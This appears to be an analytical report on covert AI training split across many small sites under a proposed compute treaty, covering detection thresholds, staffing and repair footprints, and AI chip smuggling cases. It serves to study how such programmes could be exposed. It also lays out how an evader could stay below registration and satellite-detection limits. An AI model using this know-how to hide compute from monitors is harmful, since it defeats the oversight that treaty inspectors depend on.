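# How the risk of exposure grows when covert AI computing is split across many sites

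## Why a hidden AI programme might use many small sites

Covert AI computing means running AI chips without the knowledge of the government or treaty body responsible for monitoring them. Several groups have proposed international limits on how large an AI system anyone may train, and their proposals rely largely on tracking hardware. A state or company that wanted to break such a limit could hide its chips in one large facility or spread them over many sites, each with too few chips to attract attention. Using many sites avoids a conspicuous building but requires a much larger organisation, and specialists disagree about how much this raises the risk that someone reveals the programme.

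### Counting chips

Governments would rather limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before a system exists. Proposals therefore limit the amount of computation used in training, the long process by which a model learns from data. Researchers measure this as the total number of arithmetical operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. In Barnett's example, a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can then run on a handful, so a regulator who misses the training has probably missed the best chance to intervene.

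*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is probably the strictest proposal. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. To make this enforceable, each country would have to declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The size above which a cluster must be declared is called the registration threshold.

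The threshold of 16 chips is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would cross the threshold by accident. At a good but realistic efficiency, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, which makes a single undeclared cluster a slow way to break the ban. A lower threshold would limit violators more, but inspectors would then have to find even smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, think clusters below 100 may become quite difficult to find, and concede that enforcing a threshold of 16 will be a challenge.

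The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, so splitting a cluster into groups of 15 chips does not make it legal. The violator still benefits from splitting it, because each group, seen alone, looks like something its owner did not have to declare.

### Training one model in many places

The chips in a training run usually sit in one building and constantly exchange results over very fast links. In distributed training, each site keeps its own copy of the model, trains it for a while on its own share of the data, and then sends out a summary of its changes so that the other copies can be updated. Newer methods have reduced how often sites need to do this, sometimes by a factor of 500, so that ordinary internet connections are fast enough. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "distributed" for runs with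 a central coordinator and "decentralised" for runs by loose communities of contributors. A covert programme under one government or company would be distributed in their sense.

Companies also train models across several sites for ordinary reasons, so the practice is not by itself a sign of evasion. Kryś and colleagues note that several leading companies have already trained models across more than one data centre, and expect electricity shortages to push more of them to do so. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports the same pressure on the largest clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a method for training across distant data centres that also handles hardware failures better.

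### How many sites, and at what price

The draft treaty originally defined a cluster by its computing speed alone. That left a gap, because a relatively slow cluster can still have a lot of memory, and memory limits how large a model a site can hold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a fix, which extends the duty to register to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Barnett says only that a memory limit might be sufficient.

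The change came out of work by Robi Rahman, also at MIRI, who built a simulator to estimate how much hardware an evader would need if every site stayed within the original limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The table gives results for four sizes of run from Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The last column multiplies the number of sites by 16, the limit per site.

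| Size of training run | Sites | Hardware cost | Total H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 34 | $30.7 million | about 540 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 101 | $91.3 million | about 1,600 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 625 | $441.3 million | 10,000 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 2,880 | $2.32 billion | about 46,000 |

The costs cover only hardware, not premises, electricity or wages. The runs may last up to two years, and a shorter run would need more sites to do the same computation. The model names stand for amounts of computation, but hardware spread across many sites uses computation less efficiently. By Rahman's adjustment, the 101-site run would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with a little over a third of GPT-4's computation.

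These results come from a simulator and extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. The largest published run of this type used about a twentieth of the computation in the table's smallest row. Rahman considers the finding that evaders could cross the legal thresholds robust, but is much less sure of the exact values at the top of the range.

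Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, although the largest such runs at the time had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the leading models. The main doubt it raises is whether small companies and volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. This is less of a problem for a government with a few hundred million dollars to spend.

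The memory limit changes the counts. Rahman estimates that it would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half. That would turn 101 sites into roughly 500. It would not turn 2,880 into 14,400, because the sites in that scenario already fit within the memory limit. (The MIRI announcement spoke of nearly doubled costs and of tens of thousands of sites. Rahman's full paper, which followed a month later, gives lower figures for both.)

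The number of sites needed will also fall as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, work that now takes 625 sites would take between 34 and 101 a year later, on the table's figures. The draft treaty would restrict research partly for this reason, so the number should fall more slowly under it.

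### What a violator gains by staying small

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the best public account of what inspectors can see from outside. It finds that satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their cooling equipment. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant that look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles what sits on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning and no visible signs of what is inside.

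Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, though smelters and cryptocurrency miners produce such loads too. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100-equivalents, blends in with those of millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider smaller loads, but at the same 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a site at the registration threshold would draw about 16 kilowatts.

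The 10-megawatt line deserves some caution because it rests on a single open study, in which an image classifier detected every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if its owner is actively hiding it. The chip count is also incomplete, since they think about a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner. The largest programme in the table would need less than a twentieth of that million.

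The table's last column shows that the chips for the 101-site run would together draw under 2 megawatts, so satellites could not reliably detect them even if they all stood in one building. Only the GPT-5-scale run, at about 46 megawatts, would clearly be hard to put in one place. The registration threshold explains the site size of 16, because it decides what an owner can hold without declaring it. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals, with licensing thresholds of around 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, and under either of those an evader could manage with far fewer sites. The counts of 101 and 625 sites therefore apply under one very strict rule. A real programme might accept larger sites and more legal risk at each.

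*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives prominence to the sceptic Milton Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computing infrastructure in general. The survey adds that if distributed training keeps scaling, large training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Inspectors would then depend mostly on people and paperwork.

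### Hiding from bombs and hiding from view

Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a few declared places, where they are easier to watch and disable. A violator therefore has reason to scatter them, either to avoid detection or to make the chips harder to disable, and these two aims call for different programmes.

An AI programme might scatter its chips across many sites to survive an attack or to avoid notice. To survive an attack, it must be able to continue after any single raid or act of sabotage, even if the enemy knows that it exists and where some of its sites are. A handful of well-defended sites could be enough, and guards and thick walls help. To avoid notice, it needs nobody to take an interest in any of the buildings, so guards and thick walls do harm. Distributed training suits the first purpose fairly well, since newer methods can carry on after losing individual sites. Rahman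 therefore advises inspecting suspected sites in a coordinated sweep instead of one at a time. But if a programme spread out under threat of bombing, its number of sites is weaker evidence about secrecy than it might seem, because secrecy may not have been its planners' aim.

### Two claims about exposure

Two claims in the literature seem to conflict on whether using many small sites helps an AI programme stay hidden. Rahman argues that equipping and maintaining hundreds of sites takes a large workforce, and any worker might report the operation, so a distributed operation has "an attack surface proportional to its node count", where a node is a site. For the same reason, Rahman favours rewards for whistleblowers, insiders who choose to report a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile.

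Both can be right, since Rahman describes the whole programme and Koopmanschap and Barten describe a single site. Whether splitting a site adds to the total traces depends on how quickly traces shrink with the size of the site, which neither paper measures. If a site a tenth of the size leaves a tenth of the traces, splitting one site into ten leaves the total unchanged, but if every site, however small, needs its own lease and deliveries, the total rises with the number of sites. Some dangers hardly depend on the number of sites, such as the defection of a senior planner who knows the whole scheme. Rahman also notes that the chance of discovery builds up the longer an operation runs, which pushes an evader towards a faster run that needs more sites.

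### What counts as being caught

An analyst estimating the chance of detection must first decide which event counts as detection. The least serious is the discovery of one site. With a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, this may reveal nothing unlawful, and MIRI expects that the owner would simply deny doing anything prohibited. Exposure properly means recognising that a hidden programme exists. This is a separate event and can happen before anyone has found a site, for instance when a defector describes the plan. Proving the violation to others is even harder. Rahman warns that a regulator who has identified a site may still be unable to show that it belongs to a larger training run.

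Yet Rahman also writes that inspecting even one site can yield evidence that exposes the whole operation. The two statements are compatible, but how much weight each deserves depends on the linkage probability, which is the chance that finding one site leads investigators to the rest. Rahman does not estimate it. If it is high, every additional site gives investigators another way to find the whole programme. A programme with 625 sites could lose one and still have more than 99.8% of its capacity, so it may carry on if the linkage probability is low. How much proof the investigating government needs depends on what it plans to do next. A well-founded suspicion is enough for it to devote more of its own intelligence effort to the problem, but asking other countries to impose sanctions requires evidence that it can show them.

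## Counting the people and visits behind each site

Whether exposure rises with the number of sites, as Rahman argues, depends on how many people each extra site brings in. Nobody has published a headcount for a hidden AI programme, but decent figures exist for staffing at ordinary data centres and for how often AI chips break down. An analyst can use these to roughly estimate a programme's organisational footprint, meaning all the people, suppliers, contracts and movements it needs.

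### Who would know what

The people in that footprint differ greatly in what they could reveal. The right-hand column of this table is a judgement about the typical case.

| Role | Numbers grow with | What the person probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | Hardly anything | The purpose and most of the locations |
| Researchers | The research effort | The purpose, perhaps none of the locations |
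| Installers | Sites and chips | Several locations, and that the equipment is for AI |
| Maintenance technicians | Sites and chips | Several locations, and that the equipment is for AI |
| Guards | Sites | One location, and that something in it is valuable |
| Drivers | Deliveries | Some addresses and the look of the boxes |
| Landlords | Sites | A tenant who needs a lot of power and is rarely there |
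| Electricians | Sites | A heavy wiring job for a small room |
| Power and internet suppliers | Sites | A name, an address and a steady load |

Only the planners and researchers need to know the purpose. Installers and technicians could work it out, since they handle expensive AI servers in unusual places, and a treaty limiting such servers would have been in the news. Everyone else sees something odd at most, and most will never think about it again. But many are outsiders with no obligation to the programme, and asking them to keep quiet would reveal that there is a secret.

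Industry staffing figures need converting before they can be used to assess secrecy. *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a forecast from the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs at different data centres make one position. This suits a labour forecast, but it counts an electrician who spends a week at a site as about a fiftieth of a position, even though that electrician is a potential witness. The forecast also leaves out accountants, recruiters and the back offices of construction firms, where someone may well see an invoice.

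### Which staff grow with the number of sites

Total staff can be written as

S = F + aN + bC

where F is the central team, N the number of sites and C the total number of chips. The factor a is the number of staff each site needs however few chips it holds, and b is the number of staff per chip. Guards belong in a. People who replace broken parts belong mostly in b.

If the number of chips is fixed, adding sites increases only aN, while F and bC stay the same. Going from one site to 101 adds 100a people, which is 500 if a is 5 and four if a is 0.04.

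A site with c chips has a + bc staff, so the number of staff falls as c falls but never drops below a. The dispute between Rahman and Koopmanschap and Barten over small sites is therefore about the size of a.

In practice C grows when the programme is split, because scattered chips work less efficiently. In Rahman's model, the 101-site run is about 26% efficient, so a single data centre could do the same useful work with roughly 420 chips instead of 1,616. Splitting the programme therefore also multiplies bC by about four. F probably rises slightly too, since someone has to track hundreds of leases and bills. Both effects support Rahman's view, though each is smaller than the effect of posting a guard at every site.

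### What ordinary data centres employ

Large data centres employ few people once they are running. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, cites industry representatives who said that a typical building of 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) has around 50 full-time workers, half of them on contract. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas*, the enormous Stargate campus at Abilene was to have only 57 permanent employees. An Oracle executive quoted in Construction Digital's *How are Data Centres Supporting Local Construction Workers?* gives a much higher figure for the company's AI sites, typically more than a thousand people each as operations grow. The low and high figures probably measure different things, and the executive, who works in government relations, had reason to count generously.

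Building a large data centre takes far more people than running it. According to JLARC, construction lasts 12 to 18 months, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. At Abilene about 3,000 were on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while Construction Digital reports that more than 8,000 have worked on the campus. Some of that gap may reflect later growth, but a count on a single date also misses workers who have already left. Secrecy depends on the cumulative number, because former workers can still talk. Epoch AI observes that thousands of builders from several organisations are hard to vet. Construction also leaves public records, such as building permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI uses these permits to help find sites, although Epoch AI's researchers expect to miss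 some of the smaller ones.

A small site needs much less work. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data-centre capacity takes about five person-years of skilled labour, including 1,800 hours of electricians' time. At that rate, a 16-kilowatt site needs about four weeks' work from one person, including 29 hours from an electrician. This figure is crude, because CSIS had large new buildings in mind and fitting out an existing room is a different job. At the same rate, 101 sites need about eight person-years, the same as one building with the same number of chips. But the 101 sites need either many sets of local tradespeople or one crew that visits every address.

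The smallest sites covered by published evidence on running costs are slightly larger than those considered here. Ascierto and colleagues assume that data centres under 5,000 square feet (about 465 square metres) get most of their support remotely and have no staff on site at night, while most larger ones need people there or on call at all hours. They exclude computer rooms, closets and "micro" data centres. A 16-kilowatt site would fill about two racks at the power density of an ordinary data centre, so it falls in the excluded group. Ascierto and colleagues do say that a proper data centre of any size needs a hardware technician and an electrician. This supports a value of *a* above zero, but at a very small site each role might amount to a few days a year.

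### A guard at every door

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks if no one is ever absent. The U.S. Department of State's *PSA Staffing Determination* (2001), part of its handbook for embassy guards, allows for absences by dividing the 8,760 hours in a year by the hours each employee is available to work. In its example, supervisors on a 48-hour week lose 408 hours a year to holidays, sickness and training, which leaves 2,088 hours each, so the post again needs 4.2 people. With the same absences on a 40-hour week, each person works 1,672 hours and the post needs 5.2 people.

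Keeping two people on every shift roughly doubles this. FacilitiesNet's *Operations Objectives Should Drive Data Center Staffing Decisions* calls for at least nine shift engineers at a standalone facility, and Mission Critical's *Revealing the Myth of Single Person Continuous Shift Coverage* gives ten. A building run this way has about a fifth of the staff of JLARC's 250,000-square-foot centre, however little computing it does. Small data centres with people on site therefore need many people per chip.

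Posting even one guard at each site quickly becomes impractical for a hidden programme. Each post takes 5.2 people to staff, so 101 sites need about 525 guards and 2,880 sites need about 15,000. Only a programme that scattered its chips for fear of bombing might accept even 525.

### How often the chips break

The best public failure record comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its largest model of that year. Over 54 days, a run on 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). At that rate, a site with 16 chips, which runs for 140,000 chip-hours a year, would have about three interruptions a year. In Rahman's 625-site scenario, each site holds 50 older A100 chips, which together have about the computing power of 16 H100s. At the same rate per chip, each site would have about nine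 interruptions a year.

Rahman cites this record too, but describes all 419 interruptions as hardware failures. Meta attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 54 to software bugs. If only hardware problems are counted, the estimates fall to about two a year for the 16-chip site and seven for the 50-chip site.

Other records are similar, with one exception. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from Meta for a job on about 32,000 chips, and estimates a much higher rate at 100,000. Smaller clusters are a better comparison for small sites. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two chip failures a week on 384 chips, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480. The exception is Meta's 2022 OPT model, for which a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models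 on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), cites over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 A100s. The table converts all of these to yearly rates, assuming eight chips per server where Meta counts servers.

| Record | Chip-hours per event | Events a year, 16 chips | Events a year, 50 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 51,000 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 83,000 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
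| Meta, 100,000 chips (estimate) | 30,000 | 4.7 | 15 |
| BLOOM, 384 chips | 32,000–65,000 | 2.2–4.3 | 7–14 |
| K2, 480 chips | 81,000 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| OPT, 992 chips | 8,300 | 17 | 53 |

The OPT figure includes infrastructure and other outside causes, and probably reflects one troubled run more than chips in general. But it suggests that a 50-chip site may need more attention than the Llama rate implies. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that H100s run twice as long between failures as A100s, so a site using A100s might have about 17 events a year instead of nine. Three and nine are reasonable working figures, though the nine is more likely to be too low.

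An interruption does not always require a visit. In the Llama run, only three interruptions needed significant work by people. Software handled the rest, often by restarting the job without the faulty machine. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 numerical errors to seven servers. Even a broken server can wait for repair if there are spares, and the K2 team kept four servers in reserve in addition to the 60 in use.

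Delaying repairs, however, takes away a larger share of capacity at a very small site. If 16 chips sit in two servers, one failed server halves the site's output. With three breakdowns a year and a technician who comes only once a quarter, the average fault lasts about six weeks and the site loses nearly a fifth of its capacity. An analyst should therefore expect at least a few visits a year to each working site, though perhaps fewer than one per breakdown.

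The number of repairs depends on the number of chips. At the working rate, 1,616 chips need about 300 repairs a year, whether they sit in one building or in 101. In one building, a technician can walk to each repair, but with 101 sites, most repairs require a trip. Each site also needs its own lease, electricity account and internet contract, so there would be 101 of each.

### Nobody on site

The other extreme is to leave every site unstaffed and send a travelling crew. Suppose each site gets a routine visit every quarter and a separate visit for each repair, and that a crew of two can make 200 visits a year. A 16-chip site then needs seven visits a year. The 101 sites together need about 700, which would take four crews, or eight people.

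Here a is only 0.04, because a site's four routine visits take up a fiftieth of a two-person crew's time. That is less than a hundredth of the 5.2 people needed for a guard post. So a can vary more than a hundredfold depending on how the programme is run, and an analyst who knows only the number of sites cannot tell how many people the programme employs.

With so few staff, each person knows more. With four crews, each technician would know roughly 25 addresses, a quarter of the programme, whereas a guard knows one. Compartmentation, which means limiting what each person knows to what their job requires, calls for more crews with fewer sites each. That adds staff, so it is hard to keep both the number of employees and what each one knows small.

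The number of people who have known about a site also grows as staff leave and are replaced. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025) found the highest turnover among junior facilities staff, and more than half of respondents to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) had difficulty finding qualified candidates. If one technician in five left each year, filling 200 positions for two years would take about 280 people. A government can make it harder to resign, so commercial turnover may overstate the problem for a state programme.

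### If AI agents do the research

Most of the people who know the purpose are in the central team, and AI agents could make that team much smaller. A handful of researchers might direct thousands of agents that write the code, run the experiments and monitor the training. Agents cannot defect or chat to a neighbour, and their owner can read everything they write and erase their memory afterwards. Even without agents, a big training run needs little human attention. The Llama run needed three interventions, and Salpekar and colleagues describe diagnostic software that identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 test failures.

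Agents need chips of their own, so a programme that runs them itself has to add to C, while one that rents them leaves a supplier with records of the work. People also still have to do most of the physical work, such as delivering servers, bolting them into racks, running cables, swapping failed parts and letting the electrician in. Most operators in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025) would let AI analyse sensor readings and help with predictive maintenance, but would not let it control equipment or manage staff. A covert operator might be less cautious. Better prediction could let a crew fix several faults in one journey, which would reduce the number of visits but not eliminate them.

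AI labour affects the headcount most where there are no guards. Suppose it shrinks the central team from 50 people to 10. By the count used here, a one-site programme falls from 54 employees to 14, and a 101-site programme with travelling crews falls from 58 to 18. Splitting the programme then adds almost 30% to the staff, up from 7%. AI labour therefore makes a hidden programme smaller, but it also makes the number of sites matter more to how much is left to find. In a programme with 15,000 guards, shrinking the central team makes no visible difference to the headcount.

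### Footprints at four sizes

The last table applies the formula to a single site and to three of Rahman's scenarios. The single site holds the same 1,616 chips as the 101-site programme, so comparing those two rows shows the effect of splitting alone. The two larger programmes also have many more chips.

The central team is 50 people in every row, which is a guess because there is no published figure. Every 16 chips need three repairs a year, and each 50-chip site needs nine. Crews of two make 200 visits a year, including four routine visits to each site, while the single site has resident technicians who work at the same pace. Staffing a guard post takes 5.2 people. Each site has five outside contacts: a landlord, an electrician, a driver, a power company and an internet company. Some of these contacts overlap between sites, since one power company may serve hundreds of them, but five is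 certainly too few for the single site, which would need a sizeable construction crew. The staff columns count positions, so turnover would add to the number of people involved.

The number of employees depends mainly on whether the sites have guards. Without guards, splitting 1,616 chips among 101 sites adds only four employees. The number of outside contacts rises from five to about 500 with or without guards, and changing how the crews work does not reduce it. Rahman's proportionality therefore holds best for the outside contacts, who know the least.

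| Sites | Chips | Staff without guards | Staff with one guard post per site | Repairs a year | Visits by crews a year | Outside contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,616 | 54 | 59 | 300 | None (resident staff) | 5 |
| 101 | 1,616 | 58 | 580 | 300 | 700 | 505 |
| 625 | 31,250 | 132 | 3,400 | 5,600 | 8,100 | 3,125 |
| 2,880 | 46,080 | 252 | 15,200 | 8,600 | 20,200 | 14,400 |

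## How secret chip purchases have come to light

The companies that sell, ship and pay for a hidden programme's chips keep their own records. The risk of exposure from these records depends mainly on how many chips the programme buys and how many suppliers it uses. Using more sites need not raise this risk, because a buyer can order 1,616 chips in one lot and then divide them among 101 addresses.

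Nobody has measured how often purchases expose a hidden AI programme. The closest case that has been measured is AI chip smuggling to China, which the United States has effectively barred from buying the best chips since 2022. The hardware for Rahman's 2,880-site run would cost $2.32 billion, which is similar to the $2.5 billion worth of servers involved in the largest smuggling case.

### What each link in the chain records

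A chip maker usually supplies a server manufacturer, which sells complete servers directly or through distributors. In the smuggling cases, a shell buyer, a company that exists mainly to pose as the final user, then buys the servers. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other firms, moves them abroad, where installers mount them in racks.

The fullest public account of the paperwork is a US Commerce Department agent's sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025). All the examples in the table come from it.

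| Link | Records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or distributor | Orders, invoices, delivery records, statements of who will use the chips | An invoice left on one pallet named an Australian buyer |
| Shell buyer | Company registration, address, bank account | The registered address was a co-working space where nobody knew the company |
| Warehouse | Storage orders, pallet counts, weights, photographs | Orders that gave no description of the goods |
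| Freight forwarder | Customs declarations, bills of lading (carriers' receipts for goods) | Chips declared as "adapters", with the export-control field left blank |
| Bank | Transfers between buyer, broker and customer | At least $1.5 million paid to a Houston buyer by a Hong Kong logistics firm |
| Installer | Leases, electricity contracts, counts of installed servers | None, because the trail ends before the chips reach a data centre |

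Exporters must file an electronic declaration for any US shipment worth $2,500 or more, so even a single exported H100 should have one. But a declaration does little to expose a purchase until someone has a reason to look it up. One New York shipping firm began filing declarations for "adapters" in March 2025. Agents didn't search the customs database for that firm until May, after they had learned about suspicious pallets elsewhere in the chain.

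### Four cases

The largest case concerns servers made by the Californian manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of these servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for customers in China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor. The alleged scheme also involved executives at the front company, a network of brokers and a shipping firm. The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The other two have pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

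The first known warning came from Supermicro's sales figures. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that the front company's purchases jumped to nearly $100 million in a single quarter of 2024. Supermicro's compliance staff audited the customer and paused shipments that October, paused them again briefly in April 2025, and ordered another review that August. Days after the review visit, the Commerce Department asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to the customer. Bloomberg's sources identify the front company as OBON, a Bangkok firm that US authorities have not publicly accused. Outsiders could also have noticed something, because import records from a trade-data platform show OBON's server imports falling and recovering in step with the pauses.

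The audits caught little. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that two of the accused got holds lifted and one arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The network also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Prosecutors have not said publicly whether an audit in August, an informant or something else prompted the Commerce Department to act.

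Outsiders did more to expose the smuggling in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Texas. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports seizures of more than $50 million in chips and guilty pleas by a Houston company and its owner. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) puts their exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more between October 2024 and May 2025. Fox dates the wider network to at least November 2023, and the affidavit mentions 15 companies and about 20 people, though some of the companies were ordinary suppliers that may not have known about the smuggling.

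Agents were already investigating when, on 10 May 2025, they received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They interviewed a representative of the logistics firm storing the pallets, who had seen the Nvidia name on earlier shipments and had photographs. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two workers covering the Nvidia labels, and one said this was "for export purposes". Agents detained goods worth about $30.3 million, roughly the hardware cost of Rahman's 34-site run. They also approached an employee of another firm in the network, who later told them about 85 more chips stored in his office. Fox does not say what started the investigation.

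In the third case, the sale never went through. Three people allegedly used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. When one of them asked the seller to copy his two partners into an email about a compliance review, the seller noticed that one partner's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai buyer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Another attempt to buy 500 servers in April 2024 also failed. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the seller as Supermicro. So Supermicro turned this customer away but later sold far more to the front company in the first case, where the buyer allegedly had help from inside Supermicro.

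Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the least settled of the four cases because its chips may not have gone to China. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values the missing 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion, but says that possibly none were diverted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that US officials had noticed Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold.

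*Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025) reports that the New York Times made the suspicions about Megaspeed public in October 2025, relying on more than six current and former officials and other people who knew the companies. US Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about them within days. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports that by December 2025 the United States had not put Megaspeed on any restriction list and Malaysia had found no clear evidence of violations. If there was a scheme, the number of people involved is unknown.

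In three of the four cases, the earliest known sign was an inconsistency in a customer's orders or imports. A logistics firm helped expose the fourth. No public account credits a competitor, and in the Megaspeed case the journalists' sources included officials who were already suspicious. Tips do start some investigations, and may have started others that are not known to have begun that way. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that Singapore's police opened a separate server-fraud case after an anonymous tip. Prosecutors only have to publish evidence that supports the charges, and they have good reason to protect informants, so the earliest known sign may not have been the first.

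### How long discovery took

| Case | Start | First known warning | Sales or goods stopped | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 2024 | October 2024 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | November 2023 | Unknown | May 2025 | December 2025 |
| Thai order | May 2023 | January 2024 | Early 2024 | March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 2023 | Unknown | Not known to have stopped | October 2025 |

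US authorities took about 18 months to stop any goods in Operation Gatekeeper, and between 14 and 22 months in the Supermicro case. The Supermicro figure is a range because the start date is uncertain. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) puts it at around October 2023, while the front company must have been buying heavily by June 2024 to reach its sales for that quarter.

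Rahman's training runs last up to two years, so discovery at this speed could come before a run ends, but probably too late to stop the chips from arriving. In the Supermicro case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, about three months before the Commerce Department's hold. Those servers were worth more than the $441 million of hardware in the 625-site run.

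These delays are also biased downwards, because they come only from schemes that were found. A scheme that began in 2023 and is still secret has already lasted longer than any of those schemes had when authorities acted.

### What share of smuggling gets caught

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much AI computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

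One starts from 12 publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected, which gives 530,000. The other estimate starts from the black market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. After an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, it gives 700,000. (Averaging two such lopsided distributions pushes the middle value up, which is why the combined figure is closer to the higher estimate even though Epoch AI gives it less weight.)

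For the first method, Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling comes to light. This assumption was influenced by detection rates for other crimes (25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud) and is not a finding about chips. Epoch AI gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

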